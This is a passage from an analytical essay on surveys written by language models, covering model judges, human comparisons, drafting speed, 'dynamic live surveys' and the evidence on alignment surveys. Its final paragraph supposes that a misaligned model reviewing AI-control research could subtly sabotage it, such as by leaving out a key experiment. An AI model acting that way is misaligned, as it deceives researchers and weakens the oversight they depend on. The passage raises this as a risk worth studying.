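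All three teams used language models as judges for at least some of their scores. Wang and colleagues checked their judges by having experts rank 20 generated surveys. The rank correlation between the experts and the combined models was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is enough to separate very good systems from very bad ones on average, but too low to choose reliably between systems of similar quality. One of the three judging models, Claude 3 Haiku, had also written the surveys. AutoSurvey also uses model judges to choose between its drafts, so it partly selects for qualities that such judges score highly.

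Zhao and colleagues point out that judges given only written criteria tend to be lenient and to give many systems similar high marks. Showing the judge a human-written survey reduces this problem, but a generated survey that divides the field in a new and better way could then lose marks for being unlike the example.

### Comparisons by people

*SurveyAgent-HKA* (September 2026) has the newest direct comparison between the surveys a system writes and those written by humans. The people who compared them rated the human surveys clearly better overall, but their comments varied by topic. On detecting machine-written text, they found that the human survey analyzed recent work more broadly. On information retrieval, they noted that the machine's survey left out research on ranking and any discussion of the future. On making language models faster, they preferred the machine's survey for its better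 structure and found the human one flat, with unclear definitions.

*SurveyWeave* (November 2026) describes a newer system and reports an average rating of 4.28 out of 5. This is weak evidence because the three raters were co-authors who knew which system had written the surveys, completed only 25 of their 45 assigned ratings, and saw no human-written surveys for comparison.

### Speed and currency

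One argument for machine-written surveys is the size of the literature. In the first four months of 2024, arXiv received more than 4,000 papers that mentioned large language models in their titles or abstracts. Wang and colleagues also found areas of this research that lacked a comprehensive survey, where a generated one may be the only overview available. The argument is weak for popular topics that already have several surveys, which is where Lin and colleagues found the worst duplication.

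The second premise is that machines are much faster. Wang and colleagues report about 74 long surveys an hour for AutoSurvey and 0.07 for people. They did not time any people, but estimated the human rate with a formula that assumes ten experts, five hours of research and a steady writing speed. At that rate, the experts would finish a survey in about 14 hours, which is far too quick for most real teams, so the machine's advantage in drafting is probably larger than reported.

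Checking the claims reduces that advantage. If a survey makes 600 claims and its sources don't support 18% of them, an editor has to check all 600 to find the 108 unsupported ones. At five minutes a claim, that takes 50 hours. An author who read the papers before writing has already done part of this work.

The most convincing argument for surveys written by language models is that they can be kept current, because a program can update them every month. Lin and colleagues accept this advantage and propose "dynamic live surveys", in which software adds new papers within hours and specialists revise the categories and resolve conflicting interpretations. Everyone could see who had changed what, and researchers could cite archived versions that stay the same. The plan depends on specialists who will keep working on a document that is never finished, and Lin and colleagues suggest rewarding them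 with co-authorship of the archived versions.

Some evidence also suggests that generated surveys contain useful information. A language model answered 58.4% of 50 questions about research papers correctly without help, 67.6% after receiving AutoSurvey's text, and 73.6% after receiving a selection of the papers themselves. But the test didn't use human readers, and many of the questions were about which paper had introduced a method, which is easier to answer than which method to trust.

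Even if all these premises hold, they mainly support generating surveys for one's own use. A student who can get a current overview for $1.20 has little need for one that a stranger generated and posted six months ago.

### Whether machine-written surveys add judgment

The opposing argument is that a survey should evaluate research, and that language models can't do this, so their surveys are only lists. There is fairly good evidence that they often fail to do it. Their surveys were weakest on originality in *SurveyEval*, and academic value lagged behind surface quality in *DeepSurvey-Bench*. Lin and colleagues also found several suspected machine-written surveys of image-recognition models that all divided the field in much the same way.

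It is harder to show that language models can't evaluate research at all. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI combines existing knowledge but does not create new ideas on its own. VentureBeat reported in November 2026 that AI systems had helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes that claim difficult to maintain. Several of the survey-writing systems also used older models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones might do better. But success in mathematics doesn't show that models can evaluate research, because software can check a proof and nothing comparable can check whether a survey was right to call a line of research unpromising.

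The argument also assumes that people provide the judgment. Many don't, as the flat human survey in *SurveyAgent-HKA* shows. A lazy author could string summaries together before ChatGPT, although it took longer. The useful distinction may be whether someone who knows the field has checked the survey and will take responsibility for it. If a survey says that a safety method failed, the method's inventor should be able to ask the author why. An author who used a model for the first draft can answer if they then read the sources, but not if they posted the draft unread.

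### Evidence about alignment surveys

None of these studies measures how many alignment surveys language models have written or how good those surveys are. *SurveyEval* includes alignment methods among its topics but gives no separate result for them. In Elazar and Antoniak's data, "Safety Research" had the largest share of reviews and position papers of any topic, at 59.7%, and Pangram flagged 15.9% of the papers in that topic. But the label comes from the OpenAlex index and may include much besides AI safety. The closest example of such a survey is RAND's 2026 report on AGI forecasts, which language models largely drafted and people checked. RAND published it under its own name, but one report is not enough to judge how reliable the method is.

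Alignment may be harder to survey automatically than most subjects. A program that searches only computer science papers on arXiv, as AutoSurvey does, will miss forum posts, company safety plans and government reports. It may also combine unrelated findings, because researchers use words such as "over-alignment" in nearly opposite senses.

A language model that reviews research on controlling language models might also have a conflict of interest, which none of these benchmarks tests for. Google DeepMind's safety plan warns that a misaligned model might do subtly bad research. Such a model could leave one important experiment out of a survey with 200 references, and few readers would notice.
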